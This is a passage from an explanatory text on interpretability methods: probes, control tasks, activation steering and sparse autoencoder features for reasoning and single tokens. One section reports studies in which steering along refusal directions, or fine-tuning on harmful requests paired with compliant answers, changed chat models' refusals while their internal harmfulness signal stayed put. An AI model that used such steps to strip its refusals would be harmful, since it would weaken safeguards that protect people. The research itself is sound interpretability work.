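| Pulley, energy | (−3, 1) | −8 | Force (wrong) |

The probe correctly classifies all new problems like those in training. On a crossed set with equal numbers of all four combinations of object and law, its accuracy is 50 per cent, and it misclassifies every problem whose object and law correspond to different labels. Its AUROC there is still 0.75, because it correctly orders three of the four possible pairings of an energy problem with a force problem.

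A network can contain information about the law even when a probe fails in this way. If the researcher trains a new probe on all four kinds of text, the spring unit averages out, the direction becomes (0, 1), and the new probe is always right. In a network whose second unit was always zero, the new probe could only guess. The original probe would score 100 per cent on the confounded set and 50 per cent on the crossed set in both networks, so the researcher needs to train as well as test on crossed texts to tell the two networks apart.

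### Control tasks and other safeguards

A probe with many adjustable weights can learn a labelling that has little to do with how the network organises its inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by comparing each probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a random one. The real task was to label each word in English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

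They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units gained a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy on the real task but could memorise far more random labels. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer, which could explain its slightly higher accuracy.

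Critics have questioned whether the control task is a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in a control task, so memorising is the best strategy there. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5 per cent on the random labels, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison by that measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

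Control tasks also do not address the problem with springs and pulleys. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to show that the network encodes the property in question, but that conclusion is too strong. Selectivity measures how much a probe can memorise, so it cannot show which of two properties that occur together the probe has found. The probe in the example has only two weights, too few to memorise random labels for a large vocabulary, and it would still be detecting the object instead of the law.

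A control is more informative when it targets a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

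If researchers suspect that a probe relies on wording, they can train a second classifier on the words alone. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the comparison gives no evidence that the probe detects anything more than wording. They can also test the probe on texts that have the same function but different wording. This test is strictest when the new wording would cause a probe that relied on words to give the wrong answer.

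### Eight operations in mathematical reasoning

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used several of these safeguards. It tested whether language models' activations reflect the purpose of each step in a written solution, which is close to a use category for pieces of text. It distinguished eight operations: extracting information from the problem, turning words into formulas, breaking the problem into parts, recalling a rule, deducing, rearranging algebra, calculating, and giving the final answer.

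Three language models wrote solutions to mathematical problems, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. GPT-5 then marked and labelled the steps. For each layer, the researchers compressed the activations to 128 dimensions, found the seven directions that best separated the eight labels, and scored new steps by how far they lay in each operation's direction.

On one of the models, Qwen3-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.927 for deduction to 0.998 for extraction. The researchers averaged activations over each step's tokens, then averaged the scores over the middle layers. When they used only the token in the middle of each step, the range was 0.875 to 0.995. The same method doesn't produce high scores for every set of labels. On five kinds of passage in a Harry Potter novel, such as questions and speculation, the AUROC was only 0.665 at the best layer.

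The table gives averages over operations for Qwen3-8B.

| What the classifier uses, and on which steps | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the step's position in the solution | 0.718 |
| Only the words in the step | 0.849 |
| Activations | 0.937 |
| Activations, on steps with words typical of another operation | 0.919 |
| Activations, on steps that are 50–75% digits and mathematical symbols | 0.917 |
| Activations, on GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 0.938 |
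| Activations, on MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 0.948 |

With words alone, the classifier achieved about four fifths of the improvement over guessing that it achieved with activations, and about nine tenths in Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining improvement is also hard to interpret, because the word classifier had only the unordered words inside the step, while activations reflect word order and earlier text. A phrase just before the step could therefore help the probe but not the word classifier. When Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a step from drawing on the 30 tokens before it, its score for the correct operation fell. This confirms that earlier text contributes, but it doesn't show whether that text provides a purpose or a telltale phrase.

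The steps with misleading vocabulary are better evidence, because a probe that relied on typical words should have done badly on them. Jeong and colleagues also compared each step with two others, one that shared many of its words but had a different operation and one that shared few words but had the same operation. For all eight operations, the probe's values were typically closer for the pair with the same operation, although the evidence was not statistically reliable for recall, algebra and arithmetic. This test used only the direction the probe had learned for each operation, so it does not show that operations matter more than words in the activations as a whole.

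Common words such as "is", "of" and "the" had similar values in early layers whatever the operation, but their values separated by operation in the middle layers. The probe also recognised operations almost as well in steps containing mistakes (0.955) as in correct steps (0.971), which would be expected if it detects the purpose of a step rather than whether the step is correct.

The probes transferred to GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500 without retraining, so they had not just learned quirks of the original problems. But Qwen3-8B wrote all the solutions, and it may introduce a recalled formula in much the same way whether the subject is algebra or chemistry. The labels may also depend on wording, since GPT-5 assigned them from the text. GPT-5 matched the majority human label on 76 per cent of the 84 steps that people also labelled.

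### The same concept in six forms

Changing the language or notation is a stricter way to vary the wording. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, built TriForm, a set of 324 short texts covering 18 concepts such as proportional reasoning, set intersection and modus ponens (the rule that "if P then Q" and "P" together give "Q"). Each concept appears in English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps, with three examples in each form. They ran every text through five language models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the activations for the last token.

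The distances between texts matched a table of predictions based on form far more closely than one based on concept. Even so, probes trained to identify the concept in one form often worked in another, which suggested that information about the concept lay in directions that contribute little to overall distance.

To find those directions, Yuan and Su averaged the activations for all 18 texts about each concept. Every concept appears equally often in every form, so the general effect of form cancels out in comparisons between these averages. They then took the ten directions along which the 18 averages differed most. The full activations have 1,600 to 4,096 dimensions, depending on the model.

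| Range over the five models | All activations | Ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances with concept | 0.10–0.20 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Correlation of distances with form | 0.43–0.53 | 0.01–0.12 |
| Accuracy of probes across forms (chance is 5.6%) | 33–60% | 53–72% |

Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments with easy and hard properties, where a probe can still detect a property that accounts for little of the variance. These models seem to group texts by appearance if we look only at overall distance, but by concept if we look only at the ten directions.

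Some of the improvement was inevitable, because Yuan and Su used the concept labels to choose the directions and then tested them on the same texts. When they chose the directions without nine of the concepts, the distances between texts about those nine still correlated with concept at 0.28 to 0.40. Probes in this smaller space identified the concept correctly for 29 to 43 per cent of those texts. Yuan and Su compare this with a chance rate of 5.6 per cent, but chance would be 11 per cent if the probes had to choose only among the nine.

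The forms also share some surface features. In Yuan and Su's printed sample, the Python version of modus ponens is a function named "modus_ponens", and the mathematical and structured versions both use the letters P and Q. The English and mathematical versions of an arithmetic problem contain the same numbers. Because the same three examples of each concept appear in every form, a probe trained on one form might succeed on another by matching names or numbers. Testing the probe on different examples as well as a different form would remove much of this overlap.

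Yuan and Su also transplanted activations between forms and checked how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Replacing all the activations of a text's last token with those from another form of the same concept preserved about half. Replacing only their components along the ten directions preserved 90 to 96 per cent. They conclude that the ten directions are enough for reasoning across forms. But replacing the components along ten random directions preserved about 99 per cent, so a high score may show only that the replacement had little effect. Transplanting a different concept and finding that the output changes to match would be more convincing.

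Full transplants worked much better from English into mathematics (65 to 73 per cent) than from English into Python (16 to 22 per cent). Yuan and Su attribute this to the difference between describing something and giving a procedure for it. But transplants from English into Chinese reached only 27 to 50 per cent, even though both languages describe. The score may instead largely reflect how similar the likely next tokens are, which depends on the form the model has to continue in.

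### Harmful requests and refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal usually occur together. A probe that separates refused harmful requests from accepted harmless ones could be detecting either that the request is harmful or that the model will refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the models' errors to supply the two missing combinations, harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Some harmless requests can sound dangerous, such as "How to kill the lights in my room."

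One study examined three chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the fixed template tokens between the instruction and the reply. At each point, the researchers separately averaged the activations for harmful requests the model refused and for harmless requests it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for the model's errors, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused.

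| Type of error | End of the instruction: closer to | End of the template: closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

On average, the activations grouped requests by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by response at the end of the template. This makes sense because at the end of the template the models have to predict the first word of the reply, and the two responses start differently.

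The separation is less clear for individual requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that labels a request harmful if its activations at the end of the instruction are, on average across layers, closer to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones. It correctly identified 94 per cent of the harmful requests that Llama 2 accepted, but only 59 per cent for Llama 3 and 55 per cent for Qwen2. It did better on harmless requests that the models refused, labelling 79 to 100 per cent of them correctly. These requests often contain alarming words, so the detector was not simply responding to such words. However, the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so some of the grouping may reflect differences in style.

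Steering gives stronger evidence that the two properties are separate. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the averages at each point to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100 per cent. Refusals alone therefore could not show whether the directions had different effects.

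The researchers then added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from the correct "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction might make negative replies more likely whatever the question, but the harmfulness direction can't be doing that, because it produced refusals in one setting and "Certainly" in the other.

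Training can also change how a model responds to a request without changing how it groups the request. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the activations at the end of the instruction stayed about as close to the average for harmful requests as before. A model's answer therefore doesn't always show how it groups the request internally.

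### What sorting and editing tests measure

Researchers can test a model's behaviour without access to its activations. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* describes an informal card-sorting trial in which GPT-5 Thinking sorted 60 exam questions into 18 groups. The lecturer judged that the groups followed topic and solution method. The model put eight questions under forces and Newton's laws, five under energy, six under circuits and six under optics, and it put one question with no physics in it in a group of its own.

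Sorting the questions by vocabulary would produce many of the same groups, since questions about circuits mention resistors and capacitors and questions about optics mention lenses. The questions came from ordinary exams, in which topic, wording and method go together. A set that varies wording and method independently, like the rope problems from 1981, would be a better test.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, measured what happens to an answer when someone edits the question. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly and made two versions of each. For "What is 50 times 20?", one version hides the 50, which changes what the question asks, and the other hides the word "is", which does not. Their measure of reliance on deep structure is

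share of answers that change after the deep edit − share that change after the surface edit.

If removing the number changes 90 of 100 answers and removing the small word changes 20, the measure is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. The subtraction is necessary because changing a question's meaning also changes its words. For tasks without obvious key words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the questions, although it was also one of the models tested.

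Han and colleagues tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on five tasks in arithmetic, logic and common sense. Most models had positive values, which rose with accuracy. A model with random weights scored zero. The closed models, such as GPT-4o, were more sensitive to deep edits than to surface edits. Open models were more sensitive to surface edits, but less so as they got larger.

The measure can reveal a shortcut that accuracy does not. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 to detect toxic comments, using data in which mentions of identity groups were increasingly correlated with toxicity. On test comments with the same correlation, accuracy stayed high while the measure fell.

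A high value is still weak evidence that a model groups questions by structure. A program that had stored the sentence "What is 50 times 20?" with its answer would also fail when the 50 was removed. If it ignored small words, it would get a perfect score without relating this question to any other multiplication. The test shows that the answer depends on the important words, but not that the model represents questions with the same structure and different words similarly.

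### Why the same behaviour can have different causes

The two invented networks in the section on training had identical outputs, though one grouped its inputs by answer and the other by colour. Card sorting leaves even more room for such differences. One language model might have similar activations for two energy problems as soon as it reads them. Another might at first group problems by objects such as ropes and springs, then solve each problem when asked to sort them, and sort by the laws that appear in its working. Both models would produce the same piles. GPT-5 Thinking generates reasoning before it answers, so it could sort the second way. Chi and colleagues did not let their volunteers use pencil and paper, which made that harder for people.

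A model may also perform poorly even though it represents the input correctly. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can accept a harmful request even when its activations mark the request as harmful. Similarly, a model whose answer changes when the word "is" is removed may represent the multiplication correctly and make a mistake later.

Probes have the opposite weakness, because they can find information that the model does not use to produce its answer. Neither method is enough alone, but researchers could combine them on an open model whose activations they can record. They would give the model physics problems in which each type of object appears with each law, and ask it to solve them without mentioning groups. They would then train a probe to identify the law from the activations, using problems about some objects, and test it on problems about others. If the probe worked, they could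 change the activations along its direction and see whether the model started to apply a different law. Outside researchers cannot do this with GPT-5, because OpenAI has not released its weights.

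## What activates sparse autoencoder features

Before training a probe, a researcher chooses a property to look for, such as the law needed to solve a physics problem. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without anyone choosing a property first, so if a network groups texts by meaning or purpose, some features might reflect that grouping. But an SAE is a separate model with its own training objective, so what activates its features depends on that objective as well as on the network.

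### How an SAE learns its features

For each token, the SAE's encoder computes the feature strengths **f** from the activations **a**, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as **â**:

**f** = ReLU(W_enc(**a** − **b**_dec) + **b**_enc)

**â** = W_dec **f** + **b**_dec

Training sets the weights W and the offsets **b**. Each feature has its own encoder weights, which determine what activates it, and its own decoder direction, which the SAE adds to the rebuilt activations in proportion to the feature's strength. The loss for one token is the squared error plus a penalty, and the researcher chooses the penalty's size, λ:

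L = ‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The penalty works like a threshold. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activations have a component of size *x* along one of them, the strength that minimises the loss is *x* − λ/2, or zero if *x* is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a component of 3 gives a strength of 2.5, while a component of 0.4 gives zero. The component of 3 has a squared length of 9. If that squared length were spread evenly over 36 directions, the component along each would be only 0.5, and every strength would be zero.

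Some newer SAEs use other methods to describe each token's activations with a few strong features. A TopK SAE keeps the K strongest features and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

### How features get their names

A new SAE feature has an index number but no name. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the usual way to name one. A language model reads texts that activate the feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second language model uses that description to predict where the feature will activate in new texts, and the description scores well if the predictions are right.

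The texts that activate a feature usually have several things in common, which makes it hard to tell which one the feature detects. Passages in which someone works through a problem share both the reasoning and phrases such as "let me check". A feature that detects the phrase and one that detects the reasoning would activate on much the same passages, and the name "checking one's work" would predict the activations of both well. The probe that detected springs instead of energy had the same problem, although with features nobody chose the label in advance.

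### Features that respond across languages and images

The best-known evidence for abstract features comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages. It also activated on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. A photograph and a Japanese sentence look nothing like an English description, so surface similarity can't explain why the same feature responds to all three.

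The bridge feature groups inputs by what they refer to, which is closer to kind than to function. Another feature in the same study comes closer to grouping by function. It activated on the names of pieces of code that add numbers. When a piece of code called "bar" added numbers, the feature activated on "bar", but it did not when "bar" multiplied them. Only what the code did changed, not its name, as in the crossed design of the rope problems.

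Anthropic's later circuit study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), looked at how such features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce what parts of the network compute instead of rebuilding its activations as an SAE does. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including features for smallness and opposites, while others tracked the language of the answer. Features in the middle layers were more likely to respond to both a text and its translation than features near the input or output.

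This is roughly what one would expect from the training objective. A model has to keep track of which language it is writing in, but it can use the same steps to find an antonym in any language. The examples show that such features exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers picked many of the examples for being interesting. It's also easier to find a feature for a bridge than for something like reasoning, which has no single name or appearance.

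### The search for a reasoning feature

Several groups have reported SAE features for reasoning. Their usual method is to compare texts that contain step-by-step reasoning with texts that don't, and pick the features whose activations differ most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features that pass this comparison respond to reasoning or to the words that go with it. They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

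- It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- It does not activate on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style and vocabulary without changing its logic.

Earlier studies used the first criterion. The other two amount to a crossed design, in which one covers text that has the usual words of reasoning but no reasoning, and the other covers reasoning written without those words.

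The reasoning texts came from two collections, one of difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of questions on general subjects. The comparison texts came from a large collection of web pages. For each feature, Ma and colleagues recorded the highest activation in each 64-token passage. They calculated Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average of these activations for reasoning texts and for comparison texts, divided by the pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 features with the largest *d*.

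The candidates separated the two kinds of text only moderately well, with an average *d* of 0.68 to 1.04 depending on the model, layer and collection. In one of the models, a typical candidate had a higher value on a reasoning passage than on an ordinary one 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for mathematics were also in the top 100 for general questions in the same layer of the Gemma 3 models, though a feature for reasoning in general should have appeared on both lists.

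### Inserting a few words

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each candidate most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. In the simplest version, they put three tokens at the start of a passage, scattered them through it or replaced other words with them. They also tried short sequences and tokens with some of their usual context. Inserting "wait" into a recipe does not turn it into reasoning, so a reasoning feature should hardly activate.

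They compared 500 passages with inserted tokens against 500 without, again using Cohen's *d*. An increase of at least 0.2 counted as a small effect and at least 0.8 as a large one. They used the result from whichever way of inserting tokens worked best. The table gives the share of candidates in each group of models.

| Models | At least a small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (two sizes) and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama | 45–90% | 23–66% |
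| Llama 3.1 | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 (two sizes) | 43–56% | 1–8% |

The top row covers 14 combinations of model, layer and collection, and the other rows cover six more. Two further runs, which ranked the candidates by other measures, gave 95 and 96 per cent, bringing the total to 22 configurations.

It is fair to say that a few inserted tokens activate the features with large effects. For many others, that description is too strong, because an increase of a fifth of a standard deviation is easy to miss in a single passage. In one configuration, inserting tokens raised the candidate features' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they reached on reasoning text. A few strongly activated features account for much of this apparent match, since the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 it reached on reasoning text.

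The model families also differ greatly. Gemma 2 had hardly any candidates with a large effect, so the inserted words explain much less of what its candidates respond to.

### Counterexamples for the remaining features

Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 candidate features in each configuration that barely responded to inserted tokens. For each one, they gave another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examples of what activated the feature and asked it to guess the pattern. Gemini then wrote texts that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that avoided the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest reasoning passage did. A paraphrase counted if its activation was below a twentieth of that maximum. The search stopped after three counterexamples of each type or ten rounds.

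None of the 248 features in the main configurations met the criteria for a reasoning feature. One feature that had seemed to represent solving problems in parts also activated on first-person instructions for packing china, which described wrapping the plates "separately" and the cups "individually". It activated on a calculation of the time between half past ten and noon, but not after Gemini reworded the passage. Another feature activated on sentences with "I", "first" and words such as "effectively" and "thoroughly", including an account of stocking an office break room with coffee.

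This is good evidence that the features don't match the concept of reasoning exactly, but weaker evidence that they have nothing to do with reasoning. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each type of counterexample and needed only three successes, so the result doesn't show how often a feature responds wrongly to ordinary text. Running the same search on features with an undisputed meaning, such as the bridge feature, would show how many of those pass.

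Some counterexamples also depend on how one defines reasoning. Planning how to pack china could count as reasoning because it involves choosing steps that serve a goal. One paraphrase of a subtraction problem about stickers replaced a first-person account of what to do next with a short statement of the method, which kept the arithmetic but removed much of the deliberation. A feature that responds to people announcing the next step of a plan is sensitive to wording, but it may also track the sentence's purpose.

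### Why a sparse code can favour a fixed cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. They describe the activations for a piece of reasoning as

**h** = *a***v**₁ + *b***g**.

Here **v**₁ is a fixed direction that stands for a cue found in nearly all reasoning, such as the word "wait". The random vector **g** stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It has an average squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over *k* − 1 other directions. The SAE in this model already has a decoder direction for the cue and for each of the other directions, so without a penalty it could rebuild **h** perfectly.

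With a penalty of size λ, the average energy (squared length) that the SAE recovers from the varied part is at most

b² √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

The penalty removes anything below λ/2. The quantity *u* is this threshold divided by *b*/√(*k* − 1), the typical size of the varied part along any one direction. As the number of directions grows, that size shrinks while the threshold stays the same.

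For example, let λ be half of *b*, which puts the threshold at 0.25*b*.

| Directions in the varied part | Typical size in each | *u* | Upper bound on energy recovered | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25*b* | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 256 | 0.0625*b* | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

The last column uses an exact formula from the proof and shows that the bound is loose. A cue of strength *b* has as much energy as the whole varied part, but all in one direction. The penalty reduces the cue's strength from *b* to 0.75*b*, so it keeps 0.75², or about 56 per cent, of its energy however many directions the varied part occupies. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. If the SAE keeps only one feature, it can capture at most about 6 per cent of a varied part with 256 directions.

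But the mathematics doesn't require **v**₁ to be a word. If a network marked every piece of reasoning with one strong direction, that direction would survive the penalty just as "wait" does. The theorem therefore explains why an SAE would miss reasoning *if* the network represents it only in a spread-out way, but it doesn't show that networks do this. Random variation is also the hardest case for an SAE, because no combination recurs. Real reasoning has recurring steps, and an SAE could learn a separate feature for each common one. Ma and colleagues describe the model as simplified and use it to motivate their experiments, and it can't support much more than that.

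### How a probe can find what no single feature shows

Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time, whereas a probe can combine many weak signals. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict with those from the probes that distinguished eight operations in mathematical solutions, even in steps with misleading vocabulary.

Suppose again that the varied part has 256 directions and that *b* is 1, so that the activations vary by about 0.0625 in each. Suppose also that the average in every direction is 0.01 higher than usual in deduction steps and 0.01 lower in calculation steps. Someone who looked at a single direction would guess the type of step correctly 56 per cent of the time. A probe that sums all 256 would be right 99.5 per cent of the time, because the small shifts accumulate while most of the random variation cancels out.

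This information is easy to read from the activations, but an SAE with a threshold of 0.25 would discard nearly all of it. Even a feature for exactly the right combination of directions would become active in only about 7 per cent of deductions, because the shift along that combination is 0.16.

This may explain how both results can be true, though Ma and colleagues' experiments do not test it. The two kinds of study also made different comparisons, since the probes distinguished one operation from another and the SAE features had to distinguish reasoning from web text. Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features, or that single features mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning. Their negative result covers only individual SAE features that a particular method selects, so it does not show that the networks group reasoning by its words.

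### Words a feature detects and words it promotes

The texts that activate a feature reflect its encoder weights but not its decoder direction, and the two can involve different words. For example, a feature's encoder might detect "thank" while its decoder makes "you" more likely as the next word. Someone naming the feature from its activating texts would call it "thanking", even though its causal role would be to predict the next word.

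In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measure which tokens activate a feature and which tokens it promotes directly from the weights, without any texts. A language model has an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token in the input. It also has a list of output weights for each token, which converts the final activations into a score called a logit. The dot product of a feature's encoder weights with a token's embedding measures how strongly that token tends to activate the feature. The dot product of the feature's normalised decoder direction with a token's output weights measures how much the feature promotes that token.

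The next check was whether a feature's ten top tokens belonged together. The tokens had to have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores had to be concentrated on a few tokens. Features can also group words by meaning across alphabets on the output side. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 promoted words for "your" or "you" in English, Thai, Lithuanian and Korean.

In Llama 3.1, features that detect a coherent group of words were common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. Features that promote a coherent group were almost absent at the start and made up more than half of the features in the last layer. In Gemma 2, both kinds were common near the first and last layers and rarer in the middle. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to Gemma 2 using the same table of numbers for input and output tokens, while Llama 3.1 uses separate tables.

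Averaged over layers, about a quarter of Gemma 2's features promoted a coherent group of words. That share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set by hand, but the pattern across layers changed little when they adjusted the cut-offs. The other features may still be meaningful. For example, a feature for the start of a deduction might work perfectly but fail this test because it has no short list of words to promote.

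Liu and Deng looked for one other causal role, in attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to move information between positions in a text. Each position produces a query and receives information mainly from positions whose keys match that query. Liu and Deng used the weights to pick out features that should strongly affect queries or keys in the next layer. Removing these features changed the attention pattern far more than removing comparable features did, by a median factor of at least 43 for queries and 9 for keys. In Gemma 2, features that did not promote a coherent group of words tended to have more influence on attention, and these would be hard to describe by their typical words alone.

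### Common word sequences

An SAE's training data also affects which features it learns. Training penalizes average reconstruction error, so reconstructing the most frequent activations well reduces the penalty most. A few word sequences are extremely common. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) reports that some short sequences in the web text it examined were more than a million times as frequent as an arbitrary one.

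In a widely used set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, an estimated 35 to 45 per cent of the features mainly rebuild common single tokens. For common pairs of tokens, the estimate was almost 70 per cent. To test this in the eighth layer, researchers gave the network single tokens with no other text. About three quarters of that layer's SAE features responded to at least one token. The SAE also rebuilt common tokens more accurately than rare ones. From inspection, the researchers judged that the features that did not respond to any short sequence seemed more interesting.

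This comes partly from the network. GPT-2 small's activations for a whole text were similar to its activations for only the last three tokens, even in deep layers. The most recent words therefore account for much of the activations' overall size and direction. Similarly, in tests that probed for concepts in six forms, a text's form affected the overall distance between activations more than its concept did.

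But part of it comes from the SAE, as Dooms and Wilhelm showed by changing the SAE and leaving the network alone. They added a table with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary:

**â** = W_dec **f** + **b**_dec + **w**(*t*),

where **w**(*t*) is the stored vector for the current token *t*. The features no longer had to rebuild the token itself, so they could represent what the context added. In these SAEs, fewer than 5 per cent of features responded to any single token. When the researchers rated 20 features from each SAE without knowing its type, the average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for a TopK SAE, on a scale from single words (1) to deep meaning (5). Twenty features is a small sample, and the raters had designed the method. Still, the network was the same in every case, so a high share of word features in the original SAEs can't be simply a fact about how GPT-2 groups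 texts.

### Similar texts that fail to activate a feature

The texts that activate a feature also can't show which similar texts don't. Even if every text that activates a feature is about watermelons, many other texts about watermelons might not activate it. Tian and colleagues call the share of similar texts that activate a feature its sensitivity. To measure it, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated a feature, asked for ten new ones like them, and counted how many of the new ones activated it. They did not give the model a description of the feature, so a bad description could not affect the result.

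One study used a sparse autoencoder with a million features for a layer of Gemma 2. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on the usual naming test, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages meant to resemble ones that had activated the feature, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. To check the resemblance, the researchers mixed 62 new passages that had failed to activate their features with genuine activating passages and unrelated ones. People rated 79 per cent of the 62 indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83 per cent of the genuine ones.

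Poor sensitivity affected only about 6 per cent of the well-named features. The true share could be higher, because the test left out rare features and those that stopped responding when most of the context was removed. These exclusions covered 79 per cent of the features in the largest SAEs.

High sensitivity doesn't show that a feature is abstract, either. Nearly all new passages about watermelons contain the word "watermelon", so a feature that detects only the word would get a nearly perfect score. The same feature could fail on Ma and colleagues' paraphrases, which were written to avoid the original wording.

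Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, although all of them described the same layer of the same network. One known cause is *feature absorption*. Suppose an SAE has a feature for mathematics and learns another for algebra. On a text about algebra, it can reduce the penalty by activating only the algebra feature, whose direction can include what the mathematics feature would have added. The mathematics feature then stays inactive on that text, and a researcher who looked only at that feature might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't treat algebra as mathematics.

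### What happens when a feature is removed

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested whether networks use the simplest SAE features, those for a single word. It is clear what such a feature should do. They looked for features whose decoder direction closely matched the embedding of one token and no other. At each position where such a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the network's activations and measured the change in the logit for its word.

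They tested 208 layers, counting a layer once for each SAE used on it. In 178 of them, removing these features lowered the word's logit reliably more than removing other features of similar strength. Some effect on that word was likely, because they had chosen the features for their match with its embedding. So they also compared these features with others that matched embeddings equally well, and the effect remained reliable in eight of the nine cases they checked.

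The effects were often small. For features of ordinary nouns, the average fall was 0.063, which lowers the odds of the word by about 6 per cent. For numbers it was 0.52, which lowers the odds by about 40 per cent. "Necessary" here means only that the feature contributes to predicting its word; the network can usually still predict the word without it. Liu and Deng found much larger effects when they removed features that promote a coherent group of words, with median changes in the top word's logit of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. But they measured each feature on the text that activated it most, while Cho and colleagues averaged over all the places where a feature was active.

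Cho and colleagues also recorded how often a word kept roughly its old place in the ranking of likely words, as read from the same layer, after they removed its feature. A high share suggests that other features carry the same information. On two networks, they could compare two families of SAE:

| | Layers with a reliable fall in the word's logit | Features whose word kept roughly its rank |
|---|---|---|
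| Gemma 2 (2B), GemmaScope SAEs | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 (2B), BatchTopK SAEs | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 3 (1B), GemmaScope SAEs | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 (1B), BatchTopK SAEs | 18 of 25 | 68% |

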